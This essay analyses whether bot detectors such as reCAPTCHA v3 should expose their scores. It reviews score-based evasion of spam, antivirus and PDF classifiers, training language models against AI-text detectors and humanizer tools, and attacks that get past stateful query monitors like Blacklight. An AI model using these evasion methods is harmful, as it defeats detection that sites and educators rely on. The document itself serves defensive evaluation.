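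The finer figures are less reliable. With about 20 trials, a measured catch rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to nearly 90%. Exactly 20 trials could not produce 72%, since 14 catches would be 70% and 15 would be 75%, so some runs presumably did not count, perhaps because the agent never finished the task. The figures cover only bots, so they don't show how many people each detector would have stopped at the same settings. They also leave out the attacker's cost.

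Roundtable acknowledged similar gaps in its earlier comparison, which ran five tasks with three types of bot, ten times each, for 150 visits per detector. The detectors caught between 33% and 87% of these visits, and Roundtable's own product came first. The company said it had not measured false positives, had used the bots in their default configurations, and had not yet released data that would let others repeat the test. The overall rates also depend on the mix of bots. Each type made up a third of the visits, so a detector that caught every simple script and nothing else would have scored 33%. The same detector would score much higher on a site where nearly all the bots are simple scripts.

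Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting AI-generated media, announced a bot detector called RAD-S1 on 29 October 2026. The company reported that RAD-S1 had caught at least 98.8% of AI agents built to hide their automation, while six widely used rival tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. It named the six tools and broke the results down by evasion technique. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company did not give the sample size, list the agents or report how often people were misclassified as bots.

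Without the number of visits tested, a rate of 98.8% could mean 82 out of 83 or 9,880 out of 10,000. Without a list of agents, nobody outside the company can check whether it had trained RAD-S1 on the same ones, which would make a high score unsurprising. The false-positive rate is also needed, because a detector that labelled every visitor an agent would have caught 100% of the agents. The rivals' low figures may reflect their settings, since a tool that its client has set to avoid false positives will miss more agents. The results may all be accurate, but a client could not use them to choose between the products.

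Academic researchers can have a similar interest when they propose their own detector. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that its method detected all seven AI browsing agents in a case study, while Cloudflare detected only one. This is decent evidence that Cloudflare was missing common agents in the spring of 2026, and it agrees with the vendors' tests. Seven agents are too few to estimate a general detection rate for either system.

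### What a credible test should report

At a minimum, a reader needs to know:

- the date, the product and tier, the threshold, and what counted as a success
- whether the site was a test page or had real traffic, and what kind of network and browser history the bots had
- the number of trials, how many separate browsers, accounts and addresses they came from, and the range of true rates that fits the result
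- how an unmodified bot did under the same conditions, at the start and again at the end
- how far the attacker adapted to the detector, and how many visits that took
- how many real people the detector stopped on the same page at the same threshold, with separate figures for those who use privacy tools
- what one successful entry cost
- whether the tester sells a competing product

At 20 seconds a visit, one browser can run 300 bot trials in 100 minutes. If the bot failed to evade detection in all of them, the upper limit on the evasion rate would fall from 14% to 1%. Finding 300 people who browse in different ways, and confirming that they are people, takes much longer, which is probably one reason so few tests include them.

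## Other deployed classifiers that exposed their scores

reCAPTCHA v3 is one of several deployed classifiers whose scores an attacker could read. Researchers have also used the scores of a spam filter, an antivirus program and several commercial detectors of AI-written text. These systems differ in who could read the score, how freely an attacker could vary the input, and what the maker did afterwards, so comparing them helps to separate what is general in the bot-detection findings from what is peculiar to bots.

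### A spam filter that wrote its score on the email

Proofpoint's email filter for companies put details of each message's spam score in a header, a block of technical data that email programs normally hide. Security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the model. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry for this weakness in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that an attacker could use such a copy to learn how to write emails that score better.

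A sender can't normally see the header in which the recipient's filter records its score. But some companies' mail servers returned undeliverable messages with the header attached, so outsiders could sometimes read the score. A sender also controls almost everything in an email, which makes it much easier to vary than a visit to a website.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and most customers also had a newer engine that adjusts itself separately for each recipient. The newer engine is a good defense, since a copy trained on one recipient's scores would be a poor guide to another's. Proofpoint also said it updates its spam rules every five minutes, but this is less reassuring because a new rule need not change how the model weighs ordinary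 words. The company gave no figures on how many emails written with the help of a copy would have got past the whole product.

Proofpoint advised customers to stop their servers from returning such messages, and said they could also remove the header without weakening the filter. Google cannot withhold reCAPTCHA v3's score as easily, because clients use it to decide what to do with a visitor.

### An antivirus program installed with its model

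Cylance's antivirus program gave each file a score from −1000 (malicious) to 1000 (harmless) and could log it on the customer's computer, which also held the model. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how the firm's researchers studied the code and found that the model was strongly biased in favour of a popular online game. Adding text from the game to a known hacking tool raised the tool's score from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. In Cylance's own tests it worked 50% of the time, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

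The researchers found the bias by reading the code and used the score to check whether a change had worked. They would probably have found the bias even if the log had contained only verdicts. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of giving customers the model, which Google does not do with reCAPTCHA, than of the danger of showing them scores.

Cylance distributed a patch within three days of the publication. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Skylight reported in September 2019 that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software vulnerabilities, expected that attackers could still use the remaining features in similar ways, because neural networks in other fields have the same weakness.

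### Malicious PDFs, with scores and without

Xu and colleagues published a program in 2016 that disguised malicious PDF files by making random changes and using a classifier's scores to choose the most promising versions. They suggested that hiding the score would be enough to stop it. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), Dang, Huang and Chang tested this on the same 500 files, using their own copies of two classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost, which they altered to return only a verdict.

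Their method constructs a substitute for the missing score. Enough random changes to a malicious PDF will eventually make the classifier accept it, but they will also eventually break it, making it harmless. The program counts how many changes each takes and uses the difference as the score. One typical file broke after 42 changes, but Hidost accepted it only after 60, a gap of 18. The program tries several random sequences of changes, continues from the one with the smallest gap, and repeats this until the classifier accepts a file that still works.

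At the default thresholds, Dang and colleagues disguised all 500 files from both classifiers. Against Hidost, this took an average of five minutes per file, compared with 6.7 hours for a purely random search. They then made the thresholds stricter, limited each attack to 2,500 queries, and ran Xu and colleagues' program for comparison. The table shows the share of files each method disguised.

| Classifier | Threshold | Search with verdicts | Search with scores |
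|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | 0.45 (default 0.5) | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate | 0.35 | 35% | 26% |
| Hidost | −0.75 (default 0) | 62% | 50% |

Having a score can't leave an attacker worse off, since they could always ignore it. The verdict-only search did better than the older program because it had other advantages. It used a sandbox, an isolated computer that opened each altered file to see whether it still did harm, whereas the older program relied mainly on the classifier's score. Dang and colleagues had also switched off a feature of the older program that reuses successful changes from one file on the next. They showed convincingly that hiding the score does not stop this attack. To measure how much the score helps an attacker, they would have had to add it to their own program and run the comparison again.

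A bot developer has an equivalent of the sandbox, because they can see whether the bot still completes its task after each change. But a detector that keeps a record of earlier visits would distort the counts.

Using a stricter threshold for PDFrate, 0.35 instead of 0.5, cut the success rate of the verdict-only search from 100% to 35%. PDFrate's developers had found that accuracy on ordinary files was about the same at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, because most of these files score close to 0 or 1. A site that uses reCAPTCHA v3 has less to gain from a stricter threshold, because browser agents with a trusted account get high scores, which in reCAPTCHA indicate a likely human.

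### Training a language model on a detector's scores

Detectors of AI-written text offer the closest parallel to the experiments that trained bots on reCAPTCHA. Several companies sell access to such a detector, which returns a score for any text a customer submits. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, had a language model write two continuations of the same opening, asked the detector to score both, and trained the model to prefer the one that looked more human. For each pair, the training reduces

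loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here w is the text with the better score and l is the other text. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how closely the model stays to the original, and staying close keeps its writing fluent.

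The scores affect the formula only by determining which text is w, so a pair that scores 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as one that scores 0.9 and 0.1. (Nicks and colleagues also tried using the scores directly as rewards, with much worse results.) If the detector returned verdicts instead of scores, an attacker could rank a pair only when one text passed and the other failed. If 5% of the texts passed, fewer than one pair in ten could be ranked, and the attacker would need about ten times as many queries. Nicks and colleagues needed fewer than 10,000 queries, which cost less than $150, so an attacker could probably afford ten times as many.

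In a simulated creative-writing class, the commercial detector Originality.ai at first caught 89% of the AI-written pieces at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. Its detection rate fell to 32% after one round of training and 23% after a second.

The results for other commercial detectors were mixed. Nicks and colleagues measured each detector by the chance that it rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training a model on Originality.ai's scores lowered that detector's result from 0.99 to 0.62. Winston AI's result fell from 0.53 to 0.20, but it was close to guessing before training. Sapling's hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.74. For GPTZero, the paper gives two results after training, 0.57 (unchanged) and 0.16, for what appears to be the same model.

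An attacker may not need the target's own scores. Training on a free detector from OpenAI lowered Originality.ai's result to 0.69, nearly as much as training on Originality.ai itself. This resembles the suggestion that a bot trained on reCAPTCHA v3 could also pass Turnstile, but here the researchers measured the baseline.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The same four companies were still returning scores a year later, when David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, used detector scores to train a model to rewrite AI-generated text. They also trained a second copy of the model on the same texts without any detector's scores, a comparison that the bot experiments lack. The table shows how often each detector classified the rewritten text as human.

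| Detector | Original AI text | Rewritten, trained without scores | Rewritten, trained on Originality.ai's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| Sapling | 2% | 58% | 100% |
| GPTZero | 4% | 82% | 84% |
| Winston AI | 33% | 89% | 100% |

The scores made a very large difference against Originality.ai and almost none against GPTZero, although a version trained on GPTZero's own scores reached 92%. Across these and two free detectors, the averages were 65% without scores and 95% with them. The program also used the scores to select its output, writing eight versions of each passage and keeping the one that detectors rated as most human, which may account for part of the gain. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, also from 2025, likewise found that imitation alone has some effect. Models tuned towards a human writing style lowered detectors' performance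 by 5 to 35 percentage points on average.

*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) used the scores of two free detectors to train a program that rewrites AI texts, then tested the rewritten texts on two other detectors that the program had never queried. With thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts, those two caught 0.2% and 8.9% of the rewritten texts. The program wrote only one version of each text, so a vendor watching for suspicious queries would have had nothing to notice. But the four detectors were not very good even before the attack. They averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and one of the two used for training, OpenAI's, dates from the time of GPT-2.

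Text that scores well may not seem more human to a person. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) reports that a model trained in this way succeeded by simplifying its language, not by writing more elaborately in a human style. One possible defence is to measure something that the training doesn't change. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tested a detector that compares writing style. Its result fell only from 0.97 to 0.96 when they trained models on its scores. The detector had the unusual advantage of having 100 texts by the original model to compare with, but a detector that compared meaning instead of style reached only 0.67 with the same texts, before any attack.

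Rivera Soto and colleagues then also defeated the style detector, using a program that imitates particular human authors. The program evaded detection on single texts, but the detector could again tell its output from human writing when it examined many texts from the same source together. A bot operator who needs thousands of visits may have the same difficulty. The bots trained on reCAPTCHA in 2022 lost their good scores when they visited too often.

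In *Practical Attacks on AI Text Classifiers with RL*, the blogger trentmkelly also copied a text detector, ZeroGPT, by training a model on its public scores. The copy's scores differed from ZeroGPT's by an average of 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. The blogger calls this near-perfect, which overstates the match because the copy explains about 82% of the variation in the scores. Still, an attacker could train against the copy without sending ZeroGPT another query.

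Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, shows its scores to fewer people. Instructors and administrators can see them, but students can't, according to UW-Superior's *Canvas*, a guide for university staff. Scores are therefore much harder for a student to get than for a bot's owner, who only has to register a website. Even so, Turnitin has had to respond to "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to look human. THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025) reports that the company added a feature to detect their output. A humanizer's maker can train it using any detector that sells scores, so the students who use it don't need to see any scores themselves.

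### A login score that nobody outside could see

When someone enters the right password from an unfamiliar place or device, many services calculate a risk score and may ask for more proof of identity, such as a code sent by email, but they do not reveal the score. *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) investigates which signals affect the score at eight services, including Google, Amazon, Facebook and LinkedIn.

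The researchers invented 28 people and created 224 accounts for them. Each person used the services from Cologne for 20 sessions over two or four weeks to build up a normal history. The researchers then logged in with changes to the network address, browser, language, time and screen size, testing all 31 combinations of these five signals, and observed what happened.

At LinkedIn, logging in through a Frankfurt address had no visible effect, and neither did changing any two of the other four signals. But combining the Frankfurt address with a change to any one of the others led to a request for a code. These reactions therefore showed that all five signals counted and that the address counted most. At Amazon and the games shop GOG.com, only the address appeared to matter.

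Google let some logins through without comment, sent a warning email about some, and required further proof for others, which in effect gave the researchers a score with three levels. They noted that detailed security alerts could help attackers in the same way.

The work was slow because the services hid their scores. An account's earlier logins could affect the result, so the researchers could use each account for only one or two tests, after weeks of preparation. The findings were also imprecise. Steam, Twitch and iCloud never reacted, and the researchers could not tell whether these services had no risk check or relied on signals other than the five tested. For LinkedIn, they learned the signals' order of importance but not their weights. The study did not demonstrate evasion, but its findings would help an attacker with a stolen password decide where to begin.

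### What carries over to bot detection

| Classifier | Who could read the score | How freely an attacker could vary the input | What the maker did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Anyone who registers a site | Only partly, since earlier visits affect the score | Called it intended behaviour, but kept updating the detector |
| Proofpoint's filter | Customers and some senders | Almost completely | Told customers how to restrict the score |
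| Cylance's antivirus | Customers, who also had the model | Almost completely, on their own computers | Patched the model |
| Commercial AI-text detectors | Paying customers | Completely | Four were still returning scores a year later |
| Risk-based logins | Nobody outside the service | Slowly, with new accounts | Kept the score hidden |

reCAPTCHA is typical in giving its score to customers and unusual in how little it takes to become one. It is also harder to experiment on than most of the others. A text is complete in itself, and its author can change any word and submit it again a second later. The 10,000 queries that sufficed to train a language model would take one browser more than two days as visits to a website, and its reputation might suffer along the way. The success rates against text detectors are therefore probably too high as a forecast for bots.

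The transfer of evasion skill from one detector to another is more likely to be general, because it depends on the two detectors checking for similar things. Bot detectors overlap less than text detectors, which all analyze the same text, since Google can also use account history that Cloudflare does not have.

### Whether real attackers use scores

Researchers, security firms or hobbyists carried out the score-based attacks in all these cases. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals mostly use simpler means. A gradient is the set of slopes that shows which change to an input would help most. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with industry and could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. *A No-Defense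 Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to classifiers that detect intruders on a company's network, and adds that the most practical attacks on these are simple changes made blindly, without any queries.

Part of the reason is that outsiders have no good way to query a network intrusion detector, but they do have one for reCAPTCHA v3. Attackers can also use scores without knowing anything about gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best, and a bot's owner can do the same just by reading scores. Defenders might not know about this, because a site that catches a bot can study the bot's visits but not its maker's earlier testing on a private page, which may have lasted months.

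The broader claim that attackers take the easiest route has better support. According to TechSpot, a seller on a Russian hacking forum in 2023 offered a tool that disables antivirus programs, at prices from $300, so an attacker using it would not need to fool their classifiers. Similarly, a browser agent with an established Google account has less need to fool a bot-detection classifier.

But attackers may need no skill to use an attack that someone else has developed. After Skylight worked out the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could apply it to any program they had. Humanizers and solver services are businesses that work the same way. Most of their customers will never look at a detector's score, but a single developer who does can supply them all.

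## Whether hiding, rounding or blurring the score protects the detector

A vendor that wants to make its scores less useful to attackers can give clients less information, give it later, or add errors to it. It can also keep giving accurate scores and look for clients who misuse them. Each of these measures slows some attackers down but has some drawback for honest clients.

### The case for secrecy

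The argument for showing clients less has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To improve a bot, an attacker needs feedback from the detector.
2. A score gives more feedback per visit than a verdict does.
3. Anyone can become a client, so attackers can see whatever clients see.
4. Clients would lose little if they saw less.
5. Therefore vendors should show clients as little as possible.

The experiments on extraction and on image classifiers support the second premise well. The third is true of reCAPTCHA's free tier, although a vendor can choose its clients more carefully. The first holds for attackers who train a bot's behaviour, but an attacker who runs a bot in a browser with an established Google account needs very little feedback. The fourth is the most doubtful, because it depends on what clients do with their scores.

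Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of argument since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. The design of a widely used system will leak sooner or later, and replacing it is slow, whereas a new key takes seconds to make. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find its flaws.

A statistical classifier has no key, and its weights are a poor substitute for one. An attacker can collect any number of messages encrypted with a good cipher and learn practically nothing about the key, but every answer from a classifier reveals something about its weights. In the invented detector with three features, four exact scores were enough to recover all the weights. Changing the weights also achieves less than changing a key, because retraining on similar data produces a similar model, and a bot that passed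 the old model will often pass the new one.

A bot detector therefore can't meet Kerckhoffs's standard, and it would be unfair to call a vendor careless for keeping its model secret. The principle is still a useful warning that a vendor should not rely on a secret it can't replace, and should test its detector against attackers who already know how it works. Secrecy can delay attackers. If an attacker needs a month to copy a model that Google replaces after three weeks, the copy is out of date before it is finished, though perhaps only slightly.

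In *Designing CAPTCHA Systems with Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Defense*, Indukuri, Naseerkhan and colleagues (2026) object that nobody outside Google can audit reCAPTCHA v3, and they propose an open detector instead. One version reached 98.8% accuracy on a simulated ticket shop. The bots in that test ran scripts, replayed recorded sessions or used a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against bots whose makers have read its code. The complaint about auditing is fair, since Google publishes no false-positive rates that outsiders could check. But a vendor could give auditors private access to a detector without showing scores to everybody.

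### Verdicts and rounded scores

Returning only a verdict is the most thorough way to hide a score. Attackers then need more visits, but they can still succeed. Dang and colleagues disguised all 500 of their malicious PDFs using only verdicts. An attacker may also be able to train a bot on the scores from reCAPTCHA v3 before sending it to Turnstile, which returns only a verdict.

A bare verdict hides the score only if the vendor controls the threshold. Suppose a client can set the threshold anywhere on an eleven-level scale, and the same bot always gets the same score. Four verdicts at different thresholds are then enough to find that score, because each one can rule out about half of the remaining levels. A vendor that lets clients adjust the threshold but wants to keep scores secret has to limit how often they can change it.

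Rounding, which Google applies on its free tier, only partly hides small improvements in a bot's score, because the score varies from visit to visit. Suppose a bot's true score averages 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the detector reports scores below 0.2 as 0.1 and scores just above 0.2 as 0.3. About 8% of visits then come back as 0.3. If a change to the bot raises its average to 0.15, this share rises to 16%, which the attacker can discover by counting. The attacker needs about 140 visits with each version for the better one to come out ahead 98% of the time, compared with 50 if the scores were exact.

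Rounding works much better far from a cut. If the two averages were 0.04 and 0.06, the attacker would need about 3,700 visits with each version, again compared with 50. Rounding is therefore most effective at the start of an attack, when the bot scores too low for small changes to show. An attacker could not have told whether a change helped the browser agents that scored 0.1 on all 240 visits without an established account. However, rounding also leaves honest clients with only three useful thresholds.

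### Finer scores for vetted clients

Google vets clients who add a billing account through an automatic review. According to Google Cloud, the free allowance of 10,000 assessments a month applies to a whole organisation, so registering more sites does not increase it. That is enough to compare two versions about 35 times a month, at 140 visits per version.

Vetting links each client to a name and a payment method, which makes it easier to exclude those who train bots. An attacker can get around vetting by paying a genuine client for access or breaking into a client's account. A client may also share scores for a good reason, as the owner of the medium-sized site did with Tsingenopoulos and colleagues in 2022.

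These restrictions hurt small sites. Google's free clients get neither reason codes nor the tool that paying clients use to report wrong assessments, so the sites least able to investigate a mistake also have the least information about it. Cloudflare gives its bot score only to Enterprise clients, which probably keeps out more attackers than Google's review does but also excludes nearly every small site.

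### Delayed answers

A delay slows an attacker most when each visit depends on the result of the one before. The binary search described earlier takes ten visits, and the attacker needs each verdict to plan the next visit. If the vendor answered a day late, the search would take ten days instead of a few minutes. An attacker who extracts a simple model from its scores can send all the queries at once and wait a single day. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the program makes a batch of visits before each update and would wait once per batch.

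A login page needs a verdict at once, but the vendor could hold back the score until the next morning. The delay would suit clients who use scores mainly to choose a threshold, but not those who combine the score with their own evidence while the visitor is on the page.

A client can also delay its reaction, for example by cancelling a suspicious order overnight, but this hides nothing from an attacker who experiments on a private page.

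### Random noise

A vendor can add a small random error to every score, and an attacker can remove it by averaging. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker wants to know which of two versions of a bot has the higher true score when they differ by 0.02. If the attacker averages n scores for each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √(2 / n). Getting this down to 0.01, half the difference, takes

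n = 2 × (0.1 / 0.01)² = 200

queries of each version. At 20 seconds a visit, the 400 visits take a little over two hours. The number grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise would raise it to 800.

| Queries of each version | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the better version comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 56% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 84% |
| 200 | 0.010 | 98% |

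A search that picks the better version 56% of the time, as in the first row, still makes progress over many steps. This may be how the program trained in 2022 learned despite the random variation in reCAPTCHA's scores.

Noise also affects honest visitors if clients act on the noisy score. At a threshold of 0.5, a person with a true score of 0.6 would fail 16% of the time, and a bot with a true score of 0.4 would pass equally often. In five attempts, the bot would have a 58% chance of passing at least once. The vendor could avoid these errors by applying the threshold to the true score and adding noise only to the displayed score, but then the vendor would make the decision and the client would receive the score only for information.

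Averaging repeated queries fails if the vendor calculates the noise from the input and a secret number, because the same input then always gets the same wrong score. An attacker on an image classifier can get around this by changing a few pixels each time, which produces a new error for practically the same picture. On a website, this happens without any effort from the attacker, because no two visits are identical. The vendor could fix the error for each browser or client instead, but this does not help much. If every visit from one browser gets the same 0.07 added to its score, the 0.07 cancels out when the attacker compares two of those visits.

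Researchers disagree about how much protection noise gives. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that adding a small amount to the input, instead of the score, neutralised most of the query-based attacks they tried on image classifiers, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes much the same method but notes that large noise would change the answers to legitimate queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, write that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that a determined attacker will average the noise away or make more queries.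 The calculation above supports Javeri and colleagues when queries are easy to make. When each query is a visit that may damage a browser's reputation, needing 400 visits for one comparison may be a serious obstacle.

Javeri and colleagues propose misleading scores in place of random ones. Their method alters the scores within a fixed limit, so that changes that seem to improve an attacker's score lead away from those that really would. Averaging does not help the attacker, because the error is the same every time. The method never changes the top label, so it preserves accuracy but can't stop an attacker who looks only at labels. To use it in a bot detector, the defender would have to calculate how the model's output responds to small changes in its input, which is harder for an ensemble that looks up reputations. A client who ranks suspicious visits by score would also get the wrong order.

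### A CAPTCHA that graded its answers at random

A defence can itself leak information, as did a CAPTCHA that Kwon and Cha proposed in 2016. It showed 22 faces and asked the user to pick out the pictures of Bill Gates. To stop bots from learning the right answers by trial and error, it left up to eight randomly chosen pictures ungraded, so a bot that passed could not be sure that all its answers were right. If a user passed despite misjudging a picture, the CAPTCHA reused that picture as a trap in later challenges and always graded it, assuming that a bot would repeat its mistake.

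Hernández-Castro, R-Moreno and colleagues (2018), in *An oracle-based attack on CAPTCHAs protected against oracle attacks*, noticed that traps appeared far more often than other pictures, because each challenge drew one or two pictures from the user's small set of traps and the rest from a large collection. A bot could therefore identify a trap by counting how often each picture appeared, then reverse the answer it had been giving. In the researchers' simulation, a bot's pass rate rose from 1.4% to 100% after about 70,000 challenges.

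They did not test the random grading separately. They argued that it would leak the answers even without traps, since a bot with more right answers still passes more often, and that it makes the CAPTCHA easier by leaving some answers out. The first part is the averaging attack again and is very likely correct. The experiment supports a different conclusion, that a detector gives suspects information when it treats them differently.

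### Watching for suspicious series of queries

Most query-based attacks send many very similar inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for such series instead of judging each input alone. Its system stores each account's queries, measures how close a new query is to its 50 nearest neighbours, and bans the account if they are too close. An attacker could get around this by opening more accounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 2 to 21 accounts were enough, depending on the attack.

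Blacklight, a later system, closed this gap by keeping one store for all accounts. It converts segments of each image into short codes called hashes, compares them with those of all recent queries, and rejects a query that shares too many of them. None of the six standard attacks that Feng and colleagues tried got past it.

Feng and colleagues then found that the rejections help an attacker, because each one means the query was too close to an earlier one. Their program first adjusts the distance between its queries until the monitor rejects few of them, then continues the attack at that distance, replacing any query the monitor still rejects. The table shows how often three of the attacks got past Blacklight with these changes, and the average number of queries in the successful attempts. Without the changes, all three had succeeded 0% of the time.

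| Attack | What the attacker sees | Small images | Large images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% (1,540 queries) | 100% (10,551) |
| QEBA | Labels only | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels only | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |

On large images, the attack that used scores succeeded twice as often and with far fewer queries, so hiding scores may protect the detector more with a monitor than alone. On small images, access to scores made little difference. The comparison is rough because NES and the other two attacks measure the size of a change to the image differently.

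When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the false alarm rate on legitimate images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. They also considered a monitor that answers suspicious queries at random instead of rejecting them, but an attacker could detect this from the pattern of answers, and an honest user who sent the same image twice would also get random answers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of such monitors, so some of the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms is unavoidable.

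In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published a randomised version of their verdict-only attack, which Blacklight detected 0% of the time. In June, Lee and colleagues described a monitor that caught every attack in their tests, and they report that it also withstands the method of Feng and colleagues. The monitor first looks for similar queries, then checks whether their scores depend on one another over time, as they do when each query builds on the last answer. The frames of a security video are also similar, but their scores don't follow this pattern.

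Lee and colleagues' monitor comes closer than most to Kerckhoffs's principle. It compares queries using a secret random number, which the defender can replace at any time, like a key. But it wrongly flagged up to 6% of honest series of queries. At that rate, if a vendor applied it to 10,000 clients, 10 of whom were using the scores to train bots, it might catch all 10 but also wrongly flag about 600 honest clients.

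Researchers developed these monitors mainly for images, and website visits are harder to judge. Most honest visits to a login page are nearly alike, so similarity is weak evidence of an attack. A vendor may learn more by looking at the whole site. If a page has no customers but receives hundreds of visits from a few browsers, and its scores rise gradually for weeks, it looks as though someone is using it to train a bot. An unfinished shop whose developer runs automatic tests every night can look somewhat similar, so a vendor would do better to ask questions or withhold the finer scores than to close the account.

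### What clients use scores for

Clients would lose more without scores than the fourth premise of the secrecy argument implies. They could not follow Google's advice to base the threshold on their own traffic, because a client who sees only that 8% of visits fail can't tell whether those visits scored 0.0 or just missed the threshold.

Clients can also combine a score with evidence that the vendor lacks. Suppose a visit scores 0.3, meaning a 30% chance that the visitor is a person, and the visitor uses an account with five years of ordinary purchases. If such a history is ten times as common among people as among bots, the odds that the visitor is a person rise from 0.43 to 4.3, which is a probability of 81%. If the client instead learns only that the visit failed, and 5% of all failed visits come from people, the same history raises the probability to only 34%. With only the verdict, the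 client would probably turn away a customer it would have let in with the score.

Scores help clients find people whom the detector wrongly blocks, because the blocked visits most likely to be human are those just below the threshold. A client with scores can check a sample of those visits and lower the threshold if many turn out to be customers. A client that sees only verdicts has to sample from all failed visits, most of which are bots.

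Google's Policy Engine already applies a client's rules to the score, and a vendor could do this without showing the client the number. Alternatively, the vendor could show only the distribution of scores for every hundred visits. An attacker posing as a client could still send a hundred copies of the same bot visit to a private page and learn from the distribution how the detector scores that bot. The same method would work with any other information the vendor gives clients about a group of visits.

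### Device attestation

Some defences rely on cryptographic keys, so they still work when attackers know exactly how they are built. One is device attestation, for which Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022. A device with approved hardware receives a limited batch of single-use tokens, and a site that accepts one can't link it to the user's other visits.

Attestation proves that a device is genuine, but not that a person is using it. A phone's identity can also be reused. If a phone costs $50 and can pass 100 checks a day for a year, it adds about 0.14 cents to the cost of each check. The limit on tokens therefore matters as much as the proof of hardware.

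Mozilla's *PACT* objects that attestation gives the manufacturer control of a device someone else owns. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have told sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor used. Mozilla argues that if sites had admitted only approved browsers, building a new one would have become virtually impossible. It considers Apple's tokens better for privacy, but thinks that wide use would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few companies.

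Google's new QR-code challenge has revived the dispute. Completing it on an Android phone requires a recent version of Google Play services, which phones with Google-free versions of Android such as /e/OS and LineageOS normally lack, as heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* points out. CyberInsider reported in May 2026 that critics saw this as making access depend on devices and software that Google approves. The current version does not go that far, because Google describes the phone check as experimental and still offers picture and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. But bots can solve the picture puzzles, so the check will not stop many of them unless Google removes the alternative, which would make access depend on Google's approval as the critics described.

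### Rate limits tied to something scarce

Mozilla argues that bots do most of their harm through volume, so a site doesn't need to know who or what a visitor is, only that the visitor stays below a limit. The limit has to be tied to something an attacker can't easily get in bulk, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or a long-standing account. Such a limit would also help against a bot that reuses one established account thousands of times, but it would do less to stop someone who wants only 20 concert tickets.

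The simplest way to enforce such a limit is to make everyone log in, which lets sites track their visitors. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was working with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on an anonymous alternative called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT. In Mozilla's description it has three steps:

1. A site where the user has something scarce, such as a VPN subscription, gives the user's browser an endorsement.
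2. The browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential with a hidden counter. The service that issues the credential learns that the endorsement came from a site it trusts, but not which one.
3. The browser shows the credential to other sites. They learn only whether it is valid and below the limit, and the service can raise or lower the counter without seeing its value.

Because of this anonymity, the service can't distinguish a strong endorsement from a weak one, so it has to give every newcomer the allowance that the weakest endorsement justifies. It also can't easily see which endorsing site is letting bots through. Mozilla suggests encrypted statistics for finding such sites, and warns that without them sites may trust only a few large endorsers, who would become new gatekeepers. People could also sell their endorsements, much as solver services sell tokens today.

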